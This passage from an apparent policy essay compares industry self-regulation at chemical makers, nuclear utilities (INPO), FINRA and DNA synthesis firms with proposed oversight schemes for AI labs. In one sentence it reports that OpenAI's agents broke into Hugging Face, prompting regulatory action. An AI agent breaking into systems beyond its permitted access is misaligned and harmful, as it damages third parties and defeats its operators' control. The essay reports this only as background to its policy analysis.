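The association gradually tightened its checks. From 1996, industry peers reviewed each company's procedures. But when a campaign group asked members' plants in 1998 for information that the programme required them to share, only 25% were willing and able to provide it, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). From 2005, every member had to be certified by an independent auditor every three years.

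Third-party certification seems to have changed little. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside a voluntary pollution abatement programme from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either.

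Responsible Care's auditors certified a company's management system, so a plant could presumably pass with the same emissions as before. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King argued that effective programmes need both an outside threat, such as regulation, and impartial checks. Responsible Care had added the checks but faced little outside threat. Auditors under the White House Accord could end up in the same position as Responsible Care's, since each lab writes the standards its auditor will apply.

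### Nuclear power: grades in a closed room

American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which considered INPO as a model for oil companies, described how it worked in about 2010:

- Inspection: a team of about 20 people examined each site every two years and spent two weeks there. A third were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from the industry. Those who joined for a single inspection couldn't come from the utility that ran the plant.
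- Grades: each site got a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 utilities' chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but INPO hadn't given one since the late 1980s.
- Insurance: the industry's mutual insurer looked at the grades and charged well-run sites less. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its cover.
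- The regulator: the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made its own inspections and could close a plant. INPO kept its grades from the public but told the NRC about serious problems.

INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, nearly $1 million for each of the country's 104 reactors. It paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

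INPO's best-known success also needed the regulator. In December 1984 its inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent letters and more inspectors, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. When the owner proposed a restart plan, an industry panel convened by INPO criticised it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. After that, utility executives knew that a bad report could end their careers.

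INPO now also requires members to follow the recommendations in its two highest levels of warning, and inspectors check what each plant did about them. Members must send a first record of the most urgent events within six business days, according to NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 with a section by INPO. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement, by contrast, seems to let members share warnings without obliging them to.

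American nuclear plants did become safer. By 2010 they had far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, and the rate of radiation accidents had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that today's levels of safety "are possible because of what INPO does". Nieh has an interest in saying so, because he has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer inspections by his own agency.

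INPO probably contributed to the improvement, but nobody can tell from these figures how much. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with non-members, but every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. Utilities also gained decades of experience, and the NRC was regulating them throughout. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, said in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026) that utility teams deserve most of the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists has sometimes faulted INPO for gentle inspections and asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

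Safety also saved utilities money, which it often doesn't do for labs. Place told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. A utility that avoids one improves its safety record and keeps selling electricity, whereas a lab that spends an extra month testing a model usually loses a month of sales.

### Finance: a private body with public powers

FINRA, the brokers' regulator on which the labs modelled SAFA, is a private non-profit organisation, but federal law gives it powers that a group of companies couldn't create by agreement:

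- Legal basis: a 1938 amendment to the Securities Exchange Act allows associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their members. FINRA took over this role in 2007 from an older association.
- Compulsory membership: a brokerage firm that deals with the public generally has to join, so expulsion can put it out of business.
- Penalties: FINRA can fine firms, suspend them and bar individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine up to then, and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more.
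- Supervision: the SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules. It also inspects FINRA, hears appeals against its penalties and can overturn them.

A private imitation would lack all four. A lab expelled from SAFA could keep training and selling models. SAFA could collect a fine only if the lab had agreed to it in a contract and a court would enforce it. The SEC's supervision also helps protect FINRA's rules from antitrust lawsuits, while a private body of competing labs would have to defend its rules without that protection.

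Supervision also protects the members. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. If Congress gave SAFA the power to shut a lab out of the market, the courts would probably want a government agency to make the final decision.

These powers don't guarantee that FINRA finds wrongdoing. Bernard Madoff's brokerage was a member of FINRA and, earlier, its predecessor, but they and the SEC all missed his fraud until he confessed in 2008. He ran it through an investment advisory business, over which FINRA had little authority. A lab could similarly keep a dangerous project in a part of the company that its evaluators don't visit.

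The oil spill commission noted that in 2004 the SEC set up a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The banks badly underestimated what a fall in house prices would do to them, Bear Stearns failed, and in 2008 the SEC's chairman ended the programme, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The same crisis also brought down banks under compulsory supervision, which weakens the case as evidence against voluntary rules.

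### DNA synthesis: the supplier next door

Laboratories can order genes from companies that build DNA to a customer's design. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a segment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London flat. Three years later, five companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022).

Members promise to check both the order and the buyer. They compare the complete sequence of every gene with a database of dangerous pathogens that the consortium built and with at least one large public database, according to *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, from founding member ATUM. EBRC reports that the consortium updated its rules in 2017. The new version covers data handling as well as sequences and customers, according to the 2018 press release on SynBioBeta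 that announced it.

Before joining, a company has to show that it can screen orders, but EBRC found that it never has to pass the test again. A member could therefore let its screening get worse for years without the others knowing. The AI labs' Frontier Model Forum has a similar weakness, since it sets conditions for entry but has not announced any power to inspect members afterwards.

The consortium's founders made 80% of all synthesised genes in 2009, GEN reported. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and its members still have most of the world's capacity, according to AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026). But market share is a poor measure of protection. Suppose 20 companies sell genes, and the 16 that screen their orders make 80% of sales. If all 16 turn an attacker away, the attacker needs only one of the other four to accept the order. Screening by members would still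 stop careless buyers and people who don't know where else to go.

Screening also takes time and money, so a company that skips it may be able to charge less. The US government has published guidance much like the consortium's rules, but companies are free to ignore that too. Labs have the same problem with open-weight models, because a user whom Claude refuses can download GLM-5.3.

### How well do the comparisons fit AI?

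| Body | Who monitors | What a breach can cost | Role of the state | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | The companies themselves, then peers, then outside auditors from 2005 | Pressure from peers, and expulsion in theory | None in running the programme | Fewer accidents in the early years, but no sign of lower pollution |
| INPO | Permanent inspectors and staff from other utilities | Embarrassment, higher premiums, executives' jobs | The NRC can close a plant | Large safety gains, but unclear how much INPO caused |
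| FINRA | Its own examiners | Fines, suspension, loss of the business | The law compels membership, and the SEC supervises | Real penalties, but some large frauds escaped notice |
| Gene synthesis consortium | The consortium, once, when a company joins | No announced penalty comparable to FINRA's | Voluntary guidance | Most capacity covered, but buyers can go elsewhere |

Like nuclear utilities, AI labs are few in number, which makes self-policing easier. Six chief executives can meet more easily than 26, and a lab that broke its word would find it hard to hide that from the others.

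AI labs probably share less of the damage from each other's accidents than nuclear companies do. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, Germany phased out nuclear power. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the FTC's inquiry covered several labs, but California sued only OpenAI. A customer who loses faith in one lab can also buy from another, so a moderate accident may even help its competitors. A catastrophe would hurt them all, but labs would need to act on that fear before it happened, and the nuclear and chemical industries both organised themselves after their disasters.

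Fast-changing technology makes peer inspection harder. INPO's inspectors mostly visit large reactors of a few familiar designs, and INPO is struggling with unfamiliar ones. Camacho reports that of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Another, Oklo, hoped to join, and an adviser to a third said it was too early to commit. AI methods change much faster than reactor designs, and competing labs have more secrets to protect from a visiting inspector. The oil spill commission raised the same worry about oil companies, whose technology also varies more than that of nuclear plants.

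Foreign rivals are a bigger problem for AI labs than for nuclear utilities, because a Chinese lab can offer its model in Ohio the day it comes out, while a Chinese power station can't sell electricity there. In FINRA's case, the law deals with outsiders by requiring brokers to get permission to serve American customers, but labs need no comparable permission to publish a model's weights. The gene companies are in the position most like the labs', and they haven't solved the problem of foreign rivals.

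None of the four industries offered a prize like the one labs are racing for. A utility that skimped on maintenance might save money for a year, but it couldn't take over the world's electricity supply. King and Lenox point out that regulation also limited competition between utilities. In terms of the scaffolders' game, a utility gained little by cheating and the game had no obvious end, so honesty was easy to sustain. This is the biggest reason to doubt that labs could repeat INPO's success just by copying its rules.

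AI labs could still copy INPO's closed-door grades fairly easily. A neutral team could grade each lab's security, testing and response to incidents, then show all the grades to the labs' chief executives and boards. They would learn little from the grades about who was ahead in the race, but a poor grade would embarrass the executive who had to explain it to the others. To put pressure on a lab that didn't mind the embarrassment, the team would need a backer like INPO's insurer or the NRC. CAISI can't block a release. The US government has informally held back some models, but it has no settled process that a private inspector could call on.
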